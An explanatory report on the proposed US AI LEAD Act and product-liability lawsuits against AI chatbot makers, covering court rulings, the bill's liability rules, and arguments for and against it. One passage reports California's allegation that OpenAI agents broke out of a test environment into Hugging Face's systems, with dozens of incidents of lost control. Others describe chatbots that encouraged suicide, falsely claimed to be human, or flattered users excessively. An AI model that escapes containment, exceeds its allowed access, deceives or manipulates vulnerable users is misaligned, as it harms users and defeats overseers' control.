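# The AI LEAD Act and the dispute over product liability for AI

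## Why was it unclear whether people harmed by AI could sue its makers?

The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) is a United States Senate bill that would let people harmed by an artificial intelligence system sue its maker under federal law. Its name stands for Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced it on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. It has not become law. GovInfo lists an unrelated 2023 bill with the same short name, the *AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment (AI LEAD) Act* (S. 2293), which concerned federal agencies' use of AI.

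An injured person could already file a lawsuit before the bill existed, and several families had done so. But it was unclear which rules a court would apply to a chatbot, and whether a claim under those rules could reach a jury.

### Product liability

Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defects in their products. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* includes Hawley's example of a defective toy car that breaks and injures a child. If a wheel came off and the bare axle cut the child's hand, the parents could sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by skipping a test that a careful toy maker would have run. Under strict liability, they would need to prove only that the car was defective and that the defect caused the cut.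 The maker would be liable even if it had taken all possible care.

Lawyers call a badly fitted wheel on a single car a manufacturing defect, but if every car of that model sheds its wheels, the defect is in the design. Some courts test a design by asking whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Others ask the claimant to point to a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible safer version that the maker should have used. In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant argues that the product lacked adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk, such as small parts that a toddler could swallow. Design and warning claims matter most for chatbots, since the usual complaint is about how the company built the system for everyone.

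Strict liability is less strict than it sounds in design cases, because asking whether a safer design was feasible comes close to asking whether the maker behaved reasonably. Still, the argument focuses more on the product, which the claimant can examine, than on what the engineers knew and when, which the claimant often cannot find out without a court's help.

State judges made most product liability law case by case, although many states have since put parts of it into statutes. California's Supreme Court adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, and courts elsewhere followed. Jamie Lanphear, a Reed Smith lawyer who writes about technology and product liability, says Americans have historically regarded the subject as a matter for the states and that a uniform federal law on its substance appears to be unprecedented. Congress tried to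 pass one in the 1980s, but opponents in the Senate blocked it with a filibuster, prolonging debate so that the bill never reached a vote. Families in Florida and California with the same complaint about the same chatbot therefore depend on different courts and, in part, on different rules.

### Products, services and Section 230

American courts traditionally treated software as a service, as Lanphear notes, and this often kept strict liability out of software cases. Strict liability developed for mass-produced physical goods. People harmed by a service must normally prove that the provider was careless. A patient who sues a surgeon, for example, must show that the surgeon fell below the standard of a competent one, not just that the outcome was bad. If a court classes a program as a service, its user must likewise prove carelessness.

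Claims over chatbots faced a further difficulty because chatbots produce words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a strict liability claim by two people who had picked and eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court accepted that the physical book was a product but refused to extend product liability to the information in it. A chatbot company could therefore argue that the harm came from ideas, in addition to arguing that it offers a service.

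Much depends on whether a chatbot counts as a product. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) points out that calling it one brings in a well-developed body of law that some consider highly punitive. If it is not a product, its maker can still be sued on other grounds. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes a suit that Nippon Life, an insurer, filed against OpenAI in March 2026, which treats ChatGPT as something like an unlicensed professional. The insurer alleges that a person used the chatbot to conduct litigation without a lawyer, and it accuses OpenAI of interference with a contract, abuse of process and the unlicensed practice of law. Grieving parents can also plead negligence, whether or not the chatbot is a product. They would then face hard questions of fact about causation, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*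 (2026) cautions, though strict liability also requires proof of causation.

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal statute, gave AI companies another possible defence. It shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. If a user posts a defamatory restaurant review, the restaurant can sue the user but generally cannot sue the website. The shield covers information from "another information content provider", and the dispute about chatbots is over the word "another". A company can argue that its model only recombines text that other people wrote, in response to a prompt that the user wrote. Claimants answer that the statute defines a content provider as anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information, and that this includes a company whose model composes a new reply. The claimants' reading is more natural, because nobody had written the chatbot's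 paragraph before the model produced it, while a search engine displays text that someone else wrote. But Congress wrote the provision long before such systems existed, and a claimant could not be sure how a given judge would apply it.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death raised several of these doubts in federal court. She sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The company's app, Character.AI, lets users talk with chatbots that play characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided a motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and considers whether they would support a plausible legal claim. The following account is Garcia's, and no court tested it.

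Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages twelve and over. He talked mostly with chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones* and, according to the complaint, was addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew to his bedroom and quit the basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it and exchanged affectionate messages with one of the characters, which asked him to "come home". He died by suicide shortly afterwards. The complaint blamed the app's human-like design, in which characters imitated typing, stuttered to convey nervousness, and often insisted that they were real people.

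Garcia's case against Google rested on the app's history. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed a conversational model, LaMDA, while working at Google. Google declined to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two left to found Character Technologies. Google later supplied the company with computing services and, in August 2024, signed a $2.7 billion licensing deal with it and rehired both founders.

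On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. The defendants had argued that the app was not a product. Conway accepted that courts generally do not class ideas, words or images as products. But Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her holding that the app is a product so far as the claims arise from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Claims about missing age checks and reporting tools met that test. The conversations had allegedly done the harm, but Conway reasoned that the alleged design defects had made them possible.

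Conway's ruling on speech was narrower than many accounts of the case suggest. The defendants argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred every claim because users have a right to receive the chatbot's output. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to argue on behalf of its young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared their chatbots to video-game characters and social media, both of which enjoy constitutional protection, but had not explained to her satisfaction what made them alike. The ruling left the company free to try again with a better argument.

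She also allowed the claims against Google to continue. If the allegations were true, Google could be liable as a component maker and for knowingly helping to distribute a defective product. She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* criticizes nearly all of this. Goldman argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the distinction between an app's defects and its expression is illusory because nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app does. He also fears that the reasoning about Google would expose any supplier of a model to liability for whatever another company builds with it. His objection to the distinction is strongest for features such as a character's affectionate tone, where design and content are the same thing, and weaker for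 a missing age check or abuse-reporting button, which one can describe without quoting any messages.

The parties settled before trial, so no court decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. As a trial judge's decision, the ruling did not bind other courts, though other judges may find it persuasive.

### *Raine* and the ChatGPT cases

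In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court. They allege that over several months ChatGPT went from helping their teenage son Adam with homework to acting as his "suicide coach", Courthouse News reported. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they claim strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, and they bring both claims in negligence as well. Pleading both is prudent because the negligence claims may survive if a court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

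More suits followed, and in February 2026 a judge joined *Raine* with eleven of them at the request of other families. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it. The order in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) also paused all twelve cases until a single judge could take charge, and barred further proceedings in the meantime on whether the complaints were legally sufficient. Lawyers for the families who requested coordination had told the court that there were few appellate rulings on such claims.

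By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question. OpenAI argues in its filings that it is a service. The families reply that the company chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety and that this choice is a design defect. An article in the National Law Review predicts that the answer will shape every AI company's exposure to liability, and that the families will seek internal safety tests and records of known risks. So far these are competing claims, as they were in *Garcia*.

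### The suits by states

State governments have depended less on the answer because they can also sue under consumer protection law. Florida, the first state to sue OpenAI, filed ten counts in June 2026. They included strict liability for defective design and for failure to warn, but five rested on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. On 14 October eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI, accusing it of violating state consumer protection laws, according to the Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026).

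The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. They allege that it advertised ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The complaints share counsel and long identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts. Some complaints add other claims. Montana invokes its privacy law, and Iowa has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies for the whole industry.

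California's suit of 16 November concerns a different sort of harm. OpenAI has acknowledged that in July its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state also alleges that the company ignored warning signs, misled the public about its safety practices, and told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents while disclosing only 27 publicly. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman said the state was singling out one company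 over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

These theories are attractive in large part because a deceptive claim about safety can be unlawful whether the thing advertised is a product or a service. But they do less for an injured person. California asks for court orders, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution of improperly obtained money or property, and the surrender of profits, none of which compensates a family for a death.

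### The hearing and the bill

Most of this litigation came after the bill. A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard from three parents on 16 September 2025, four months after Conway's ruling and three weeks after the Raines filed their complaint. Garcia (2025) described design features such as a memory that builds up a psychiatric profile of a child. Matthew Raine also testified. The third parent had until then been anonymous in her own lawsuit against Character.AI. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), she said that her teenage son, who has autism, had been groomed and psychologically abused through an app that its maker marketed as fun and safe.

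Durbin previewed the bill at that hearing, and he and Hawley introduced it thirteen days later. Their one-page summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, says that chatbots "have contributed to the deaths of multiple teenagers". Lanphear objected to similar language in the bill's findings because no court had yet held a chatbot company liable for any of those deaths. The bill would class AI systems as products by statute, so that a family's right to plead strict liability would no longer depend on whether a particular judge considered an AI system a product.

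## What would the bill make developers and deployers liable for?

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) uses the term "covered product" for any AI system. A developer is liable to a claimant who proves any one of four kinds of claim under the usual civil standard, that the facts are more likely true than not. Every claim also requires proximate cause, a link between the defect or failing and the harm that is close enough to count legally.

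The bill would classify AI as a product, but companies could still raise some defences. No provision mentions Section 230, so a court would have to work out how the two federal statutes fit together, although a law firm's client alert, Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), treats the classification as ruling out Section 230 arguments. A company could also invoke the First Amendment. One of the bill's findings states that its rules do not implicate "expressive speech", but a finding by Congress cannot override the Constitution.

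### AI systems, designs and harms

The bill defines an AI system as any software, data system, application, tool or utility that can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions. It may use machine learning, statistical or symbolic models, or "other algorithmic or computational methods (whether dynamic or static)". A symbolic model follows rules that people wrote, and a static method does not change with use. The definition therefore covers chatbots, a bank's credit-scoring formula and probably a spreadsheet that recommends how much stock a shop should order. It has no threshold for size, computing power or revenue.

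The bill defines "developer" and "deployer" just as broadly. Both terms cover personal as well as commercial use, so a student who codes a chess program for her own use is a developer, and anyone who plays against it is a deployer.

Under the bill, "design" includes the choice of training data and the system's training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning. It also includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could not defend itself merely by showing that no engineer intended a chatbot to flatter a suicidal user. But that phrase is in a clause about the "usual result" of development, so the developer could argue that a single, highly unusual reply was not part of the design.

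"Harm" covers death, physical injury and illness, and damage to property other than the product itself. It also covers financial or reputational injury, emotional distress, mental anguish and "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". It isn't clear whether the offensiveness requirement applies only to distortion or also to distress. Family members can claim for losses resulting from any of these harms, such as the loss of a relative's companionship.

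Leake & Andersson trace the bill in part to a model statute from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a generally business-friendly group that drafts bills for state legislators. ALEC's *Product Liability Act*, which was meant to contain product liability, has nearly the same definitions of design and express warranty as the bill, but the sponsors removed several of its limits. ALEC's definition of harm omits financial and reputational injury, and its act bars claims for emotional harm unless the claimant also suffered a related physical injury, illness or death at the time.

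### Four ways to sue a developer

An invented case shows how the claims differ. A developer trains a language model and builds a homework chatbot on it. A tutoring company licenses the finished chatbot, adds its own logo and sells subscriptions to families. A 15-year-old asks the chatbot for help with a chemistry project. It tells her to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes damage her lungs.

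She could claim that the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design. The bill would then require her to prove that, at the time of sale or distribution, a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the chatbot was not reasonably safe without it. One obvious candidate is a filter that checks suggested experiments against a list of dangerous mixtures. The developer might reply that the filter would have blocked too many harmless experiments, and experts would argue over its benefits and drawbacks.

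A plaintiff would not have to prove that a safer design was possible if the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term that Leake & Andersson note the bill does not define. This exception would matter most for products that no redesign could make acceptably safe. Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, distinguish between asking whether a maker could have built a safer version of the same kind of product and asking whether the whole category does more harm than good. They write that American courts have never imposed liability on the second ground. A developer can make a homework chatbot safer without turning it into a different kind of product, but that may not be true of a chatbot that plays a romantic partner for twelve-year-olds, and the exception might cover it.

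The girl may be unable to identify what went wrong inside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI harms are difficult to trace to specific design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. The bill would let a court infer a defect from the circumstances if the incident was of a kind that "ordinarily" results from one and did not result solely from other causes. Lanphear doubts that "ordinarily" means much for a large model, whose output varies with its training data, its safeguards and the user's prompt. She also notes that the usual state rule is stricter, because it requires claimants to exclude other reasonable explanations. Her doubt seems less persuasive in the chemistry case, since a working homework chatbot does not ordinarily recommend poisonous fumes, and more persuasive for a depressed user's decline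 over several months. Even if the court inferred a defect, a problem would remain, because the girl would not have shown carelessness. It is also unclear whether she would still have to propose an alternative design when she could not name the flaw.

A failure-to-warn claim also requires a lack of reasonable care. The plaintiff would have to show that reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced the risk, and that the developer knew of the danger or should have foreseen it given the scientific knowledge of the time. The developer need not warn of a risk that is open and obvious to an ordinary user, but the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to users under 18. A presumption normally shifts the burden of proof, so the developer could still try to show that the risk was obvious, for example because her class had studied these chemicals a month earlier. Barnes & Thornburg therefore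 overstate the rule when they describe the defence as unavailable against minors.

If the developer had promised that the chatbot was "safe for unsupervised use by children", she could sue for breach of an express warranty. She would need to prove that the developer made the promise, that the chatbot didn't meet it and that this harmed her, but not that the developer was careless. ALEC's model bill also requires that she reasonably relied on the promise. The AI LEAD Act omits that requirement, although the promise could hardly have caused her injury if neither she nor her parents ever saw it.

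Her remaining option is strict liability, which would require her to prove that the chatbot was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when used, or misused, in a reasonably foreseeable way. It would not matter how careful the developer had been or that her family had bought the subscription from the tutoring company. The developer would avoid liability only if a deployer's substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm.

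### What does strict liability require?

The bill applies the alternative-design test to negligence claims but not to strict liability claims. A claimant who could not describe a safer design might therefore avoid the test by pleading strict liability on the same facts. Lanphear notes that most states divide strict liability by type of defect, while the bill uses a single category, "defective condition", and does not define it.

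The mismatch arises because the bill combines wording from two Restatements, which are the American Law Institute's summaries of the law. Its alternative-design test closely follows the influential *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998. Twerski and Henderson, who drafted that Restatement, describe the test as negligence in substance. The phrase "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" comes from the previous Restatement, whose drafters, according to Twerski and Henderson, were thinking almost entirely of manufacturing defects.

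A court might fill the gap by asking whether the chatbot was as safe as ordinary consumers expect. Twerski and Henderson reject this test for products that work as intended, because it leaves the result to "the jury's whim", and they count only a minority of states that use it. Clune (2024), in the *Fordham Law Review*, defends it as necessary, arguing that the 1998 Restatement fails to keep product liability distinct from negligence and lets judges end cases before a jury can weigh the evidence. Another court might apply the alternative-design test to strict liability, even though the bill's provision on alternative designs points to the negligence claim. The text gives some support for this, because the provision refers to products that are "unreasonably dangerous", and of the two claims only strict liability uses those words.

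The choice of reading matters a great deal to developers. On the literal reading, a claimant can win without proving carelessness or a safer design. But the claimant cannot use the rule on inferring a defect, because the drafters tied that rule to negligence too.

The bill would also have courts judge a design, and a defective condition, as of the "time of sale or distribution", which is hard to apply to AI because developers keep changing their models after release. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* observes that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful after taking in new data. A court could treat each update as a new distribution, which would cover an update that made the chatbot worse. That reading would help less against a developer who learned of a danger after launch and changed nothing. For warnings, the relevant moment is when the product left the developer's control,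 but a model that runs on the developer's own servers arguably never leaves it.

The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer that keeps control of a product remains liable for defects that arise from later software updates or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety.

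### Breaking and obeying safety rules

If a state statute required children's chatbots to block instructions for dangerous experiments and a developer ignored it, the bill would require a court to treat the chatbot as defective with respect to that risk. A court could consider a developer's compliance with the statute but could still find the chatbot defective.

The same imbalance appears, in nearly the same words, in section 4 of the *Restatement (Third)*. The reasoning is that safety law sets a minimum, and a careful company may need to do more. *Product Liability*, from the American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns to limit civil liability, lists a state reform that works differently. Under it, breaking a standard creates a presumption of liability, and meeting one creates a presumption that the product was sound. Either side may present evidence to the contrary.

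The EU directive also treats the two cases unequally, but gives the manufacturer more room to defend itself. If a claimant shows that a product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered, the court presumes a defect, and the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. Lanphear concludes that the American bill is more aggressive. The gap is probably narrower than she suggests, because the directive elsewhere defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. A manufacturer that admits to falling short of such a requirement may have little basis for rebutting the presumption. A clearer difference is that the directive exempts a manufacturer who proves that the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, for instance because a regulation mandated the dangerous feature, while the bill has no such exemption.

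The directive also compensates a narrower range of harms. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognized psychological damage, property damage and the loss of non-professional data, but not reputational harm or purely financial loss.

### When the deployer pays

In the basic version of the chemistry case, the tutoring company owes nothing, because a deployer is not liable just for licensing a system. If the girl sued both companies, and the developer was within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss the tutoring company from the case at its request.

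This assumes that the tutoring company is only a deployer. If it had written its own application around the developer's model, that application would itself fit the definition of an AI system, and the company would be its developer. Many firms that license models do this, so the protection for deployers may cover fewer businesses than it appears to.

Suppose the tutoring company removed the developer's safety filter to make the chatbot answer faster. A deployer is liable as if it were a developer when it makes a substantial modification, or when it intentionally misuses the system contrary to its intended use and so causes the harm. Removing the filter is a substantial modification if it changed the software's design or function in a way the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated. If the developer had supplied a setting to turn the filter off, it presumably anticipated that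 customers would use it, and the company might escape liability while the developer did not.

If the company did tamper with the filter, but the model also suggested dangerous mixtures too readily, a jury might award the girl $1 million and attribute 70% of the harm to the tutoring company and 30% to the developer. Under the bill, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", a phrase that combines two incompatible rules. Joint and several liability normally lets a claimant collect the whole sum from either defendant, whereas liability for a portion means that each pays only its own share, here $700,000 and $300,000. If the tutoring company goes bankrupt, the girl receives $1 million from the developer under the first rule and $300,000 under the second. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill mentions joint and several liability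 but not portions, which suggests that the sponsors intended ordinary joint and several liability.

In another variation, the tutoring company changes nothing, but the developer is abroad and beyond the reach of American courts. The company is then liable in the developer's place and may have to pay the full $1 million. The same applies if the developer is insolvent or otherwise cannot be held to account for the harm. The company may seek reimbursement and legal costs from the developer, though it may recover little from a firm that American courts cannot reach. If the company had also tampered with the filter and was 70% responsible, it could seek only the developer's $300,000 share.

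Without the stand-in rule, the girl might win her case and collect nothing. *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes a way to allocate liability for AI agents, suggests that strict liability, compulsory insurance or no-fault compensation funds are better suited to cases where the responsible party cannot pay. The bill puts the risk on the deployer instead of requiring insurance or creating a fund. ALEC's model has a similar rule for shops and distributors, but the bill's definition of a deployer covers anyone who uses an AI system. A small dental practice that answers patients' questions with a foreign chatbot could be held responsible for a design it had no way to inspect.

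Under the bill, a foreign developer would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering an AI system there, and report any change within 15 days. The US Attorney General would keep a public register of agents and could ask a court to stop a developer that has no agent from deploying its systems. An agent would make it easier to start a lawsuit against a foreign developer, but would not ensure that the company pays the judgment.

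### Who may sue, and by when

The US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue in federal court. They could seek court orders, compensation for individuals, and reasonable legal fees. Only the US Attorney General could obtain civil penalties. The bill sets no amount for these penalties and does not cap damages.

That list does not include businesses. The section that creates the right to sue gives it to an "individual". The bill defines "person" to include corporations, so a drafter who wanted to cover companies would normally have used that word. Yet the headings of the liability provisions refer to "harm to business or consumer", and the findings include concern for small businesses. Under a literal reading, a shop that failed because its forecasting software was defective would have suffered a "harm" but could not sue for it. If the sponsors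 want businesses to have that right, they could fix this by changing one word.

Companies could not use contracts to avoid these claims. The bill forbids terms that waive a right, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability, and courts would not enforce such terms. This applies to both a user's terms of service and a contract between developer and deployer. The bill does not mention arbitration by name, but a clause that sends every dispute to private arbitration would probably fail because it rules out the courts. The ban also protects rights under state law, which the bill would largely leave in place.

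A claimant has four years to sue from the day she discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For a minor, the four years do not start until she turns 18. If the girl in the chemistry case was born on 1 May 2011 and learned on 1 October 2026 that the chatbot's advice had injured her lungs, she would turn 18 on 1 May 2029 and could sue until 1 May 2033. Her parents get no such extension for their own losses, so if they learned the cause the same day, they could sue only until 1 October 2030.

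The bill would apply to any suit filed under it on or after the day it becomes law, even if the harm and the conduct that caused it came earlier. Barnes & Thornburg flags this as a possible due process problem. A family that discovered in 2025 how a chatbot had injured an adult relative could still sue in 2028 under a law that did not exist when the injury happened. The families already suing OpenAI in San Francisco would not benefit automatically, because their cases are in state court and began before any enactment. They would have to file again in federal court to use the new right.

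## Who supports and opposes the bill, and how strong are their arguments?

Twelve organizations endorsed the bill when Durbin and Hawley introduced it, and the Senate Judiciary Committee published statements from eight of them.

Trial lawyers have the clearest financial interest in the bill. The American Association for Justice is their national association, and the Social Media Victims Law Center is a firm that sues technology companies on behalf of families. The prospect of recovering legal fees would make more cases worth bringing, and the ban on restrictive contract terms would help keep those cases in court. Linda Lipsen, the association's chief executive, welcomed the chance for victims to appear before "a judge and jury". The Tech Justice Law Project also works on lawsuits against technology companies.

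Fairplay for Kids, ParentsSOS, Parents RISE! and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) want to protect children. NCOSE (2025) pointed to findings that Meta's chatbots would engage children in romantic or sensual conversations. The Human Line Project is concerned with the emotional harm chatbots do to their users. The policy groups Encode AI, Issue One and the Transparency Coalition want firmer rules for technology companies. The Center for Humane Technology is not on the sponsors' list, but it commended the bill in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*.

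Bria AI, which sells image-generating models, is the only AI company among the twelve. It markets itself as responsible and would benefit if less careful rivals had to pay for their mistakes. Its chief AI strategy officer, Vered Horesh, said the bill's greatest value was in moving beyond punishment after the fact by setting clear standards for development. But the bill sets few standards in advance and works almost entirely through lawsuits after someone has been hurt.

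### The case for liability

Supporters mainly argue that liability gives companies a financial reason to make their products safer. Suppose a safety filter would cost a chatbot company $1 million a year and prevent injuries that would cost families $3 million. The company saves $1 million by leaving the filter out if the families bear those losses, but saves $2 million by including it if it would otherwise have to compensate them. Meetali Jain, who runs the Tech Justice Law Project, says liability makes companies think about safety throughout development, not only when something fails. This incentive depends on victims being able to trace their injuries to the product and suing, and on the company being able to pay.

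Supporters also argue that AI should not be an exception to product liability. The Transparency Coalition compares it with car brakes and aspirin, and Adam Billen of Encode AI compares it with cars, toys and pharmaceuticals. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that useful or novel products deserve immunity. But federal agencies also regulate cars, toys and drugs, so lawsuits alone don't explain their safety record.

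Billen and Issue One's Alix Fraser also point to Section 230, which they say let social media companies escape responsibility for harming children. R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* draws the opposite lesson, crediting the law's liability shield with helping to build a digital economy worth $4.9 trillion, or 18% of US gross domestic product. That figure covers far more than the businesses that rely on Section 230, and nobody can know how the internet would have developed without it. Section 230 is also a loose precedent, since the bill mostly concerns what a company's own product does, not what other people post.

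### The critics

Jack Nicastro attacked the bill within days in the libertarian magazine Reason. His article, *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, argued that developers would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools", which would hurt America's lead in AI. R Street, a free-market think tank, also criticizes the bill by name. So does Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that favours an open internet, in *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*. Lanphear, who writes from the defence side of product liability, thought the bill unlikely to pass as written. Barnes & Thornburg pointed out several weaknesses while advising clients to keep careful records.

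Other groups have not taken a position on S. 2937, but their arguments against similar rules are relevant to it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized the same kinds of legal claim in March 2026, but in a much larger draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn. That draft incorporated Durbin and Hawley's proposal, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, testified against a strict liability bill in Illinois. Lyons (2025) argued against special liability rules for AI in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, eleven days before S. 2937 appeared.

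### Are the definitions too broad?

The bill's wide definition of harm is a larger problem than its wide definition of an AI system. The maker of a stock-ordering spreadsheet covered by the bill would be liable only if the spreadsheet harmed someone in a way the bill recognizes. Lanphear asks what "distortion" of behaviour is, how anyone would prove it, and what reputational injury would mean for an AI product. Together, the two definitions could let someone sue the developer of a credit-scoring formula that caused them to be denied a mortgage. Some supporters want that result. The Center for Humane Technology hopes the bill will address harms including economic damage from automated decisions.

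In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a narrower model bill for state legislatures. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) classes only frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, as products. This definition would exclude spreadsheets, but it might also exclude a companion app that runs on a small, cheap model, even though a chatbot does not have to be very capable to harm a lonely teenager.

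### Can a product be defective if its output varies?

NetChoice contrasts AI with a brake pad, which stays the same after manufacture and fails in predictable ways. Cato makes a similar point about nondeterministic models, which can give different answers to the same question.

A chatbot's answers vary, so a defect may not show in one conversation, but testers can measure how often it appears across many. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 30 of 10,000 test conversations, and a feasible change would cut that to 3, a jury can understand the difference. Courts already hear claims about drugs, which also injure some patients and not others. But testing can't determine what rate is acceptable, and the bill doesn't set one. R Street objects that the bill's "indeterminate and open-ended standards" would push developers to obey the strictest possible reading. That objection is weak against the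 duty of reasonable care, which is just as open-ended for every other industry. It is stronger against the strict liability claim, because the bill doesn't define "defective condition". Congress could list factors for deciding whether an AI model is defective, as Tsalidis's model bill does.

Cato adds that developers discover some harms only after release. It cites an OpenAI model that flattered users excessively until they complained and the company made changes. Cato fears that liability would lead companies to delay such releases. Some delay may be worthwhile, since ordinary users discovered the fault, but nobody knows how much testing it would have taken to find it before release.

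### Small and open-weight developers

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. Public Knowledge argues that these developers would face liability for uses they cannot control and would lack the money to pay a court judgment, whereas an occasional wrongful death suit would be a nuisance for OpenAI.

Public Knowledge overstates its case. It says developers would have to prove that they used a reasonable alternative design or that none existed, but the bill puts the burden on the claimant. It also says developers could be strictly liable for unforeseeable uses, which the bill excludes. Its underlying worry is still sound, and the bill's wording makes it worse. Developers can't use the defence that a deployer's substantial modification caused the harm if they authorized the change or should have anticipated it. Open licences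 authorize changes, and everyone in the field expects some people to remove a model's safeguards. Open-weight developers might therefore be unable to use the defence when they most need it.

Small companies that keep their models private must pay to defend lawsuits even when they win, as Cato notes. Exempting small developers would solve this, but it would leave the people they harm without compensation for injuries that can be as serious as those caused by large companies.

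A later article, Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, objects to holding developers responsible for their users' misdeeds, and says Hawley would never accept such a rule for gun makers. The comparison is partly fair, since the bill's strict liability claim covers foreseeable misuse. But part of gun makers' protection comes from a law Congress passed in 2005, and the chatbot lawsuits mostly allege that the product itself harmed its user. The article also quotes Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who says strict liability would have discouraged the experiments behind AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold fits the bill's definition of an AI system, but it is a poor example because laboratories normally test its predictions before an error can affect a patient.

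### Retroactivity

Barnes & Thornburg's concern about the bill's retroactive reach is harder to answer. Supporters defend the bill mainly as an incentive to design safer products, but a statute passed in 2027 cannot change how a company designed a chatbot in 2024.

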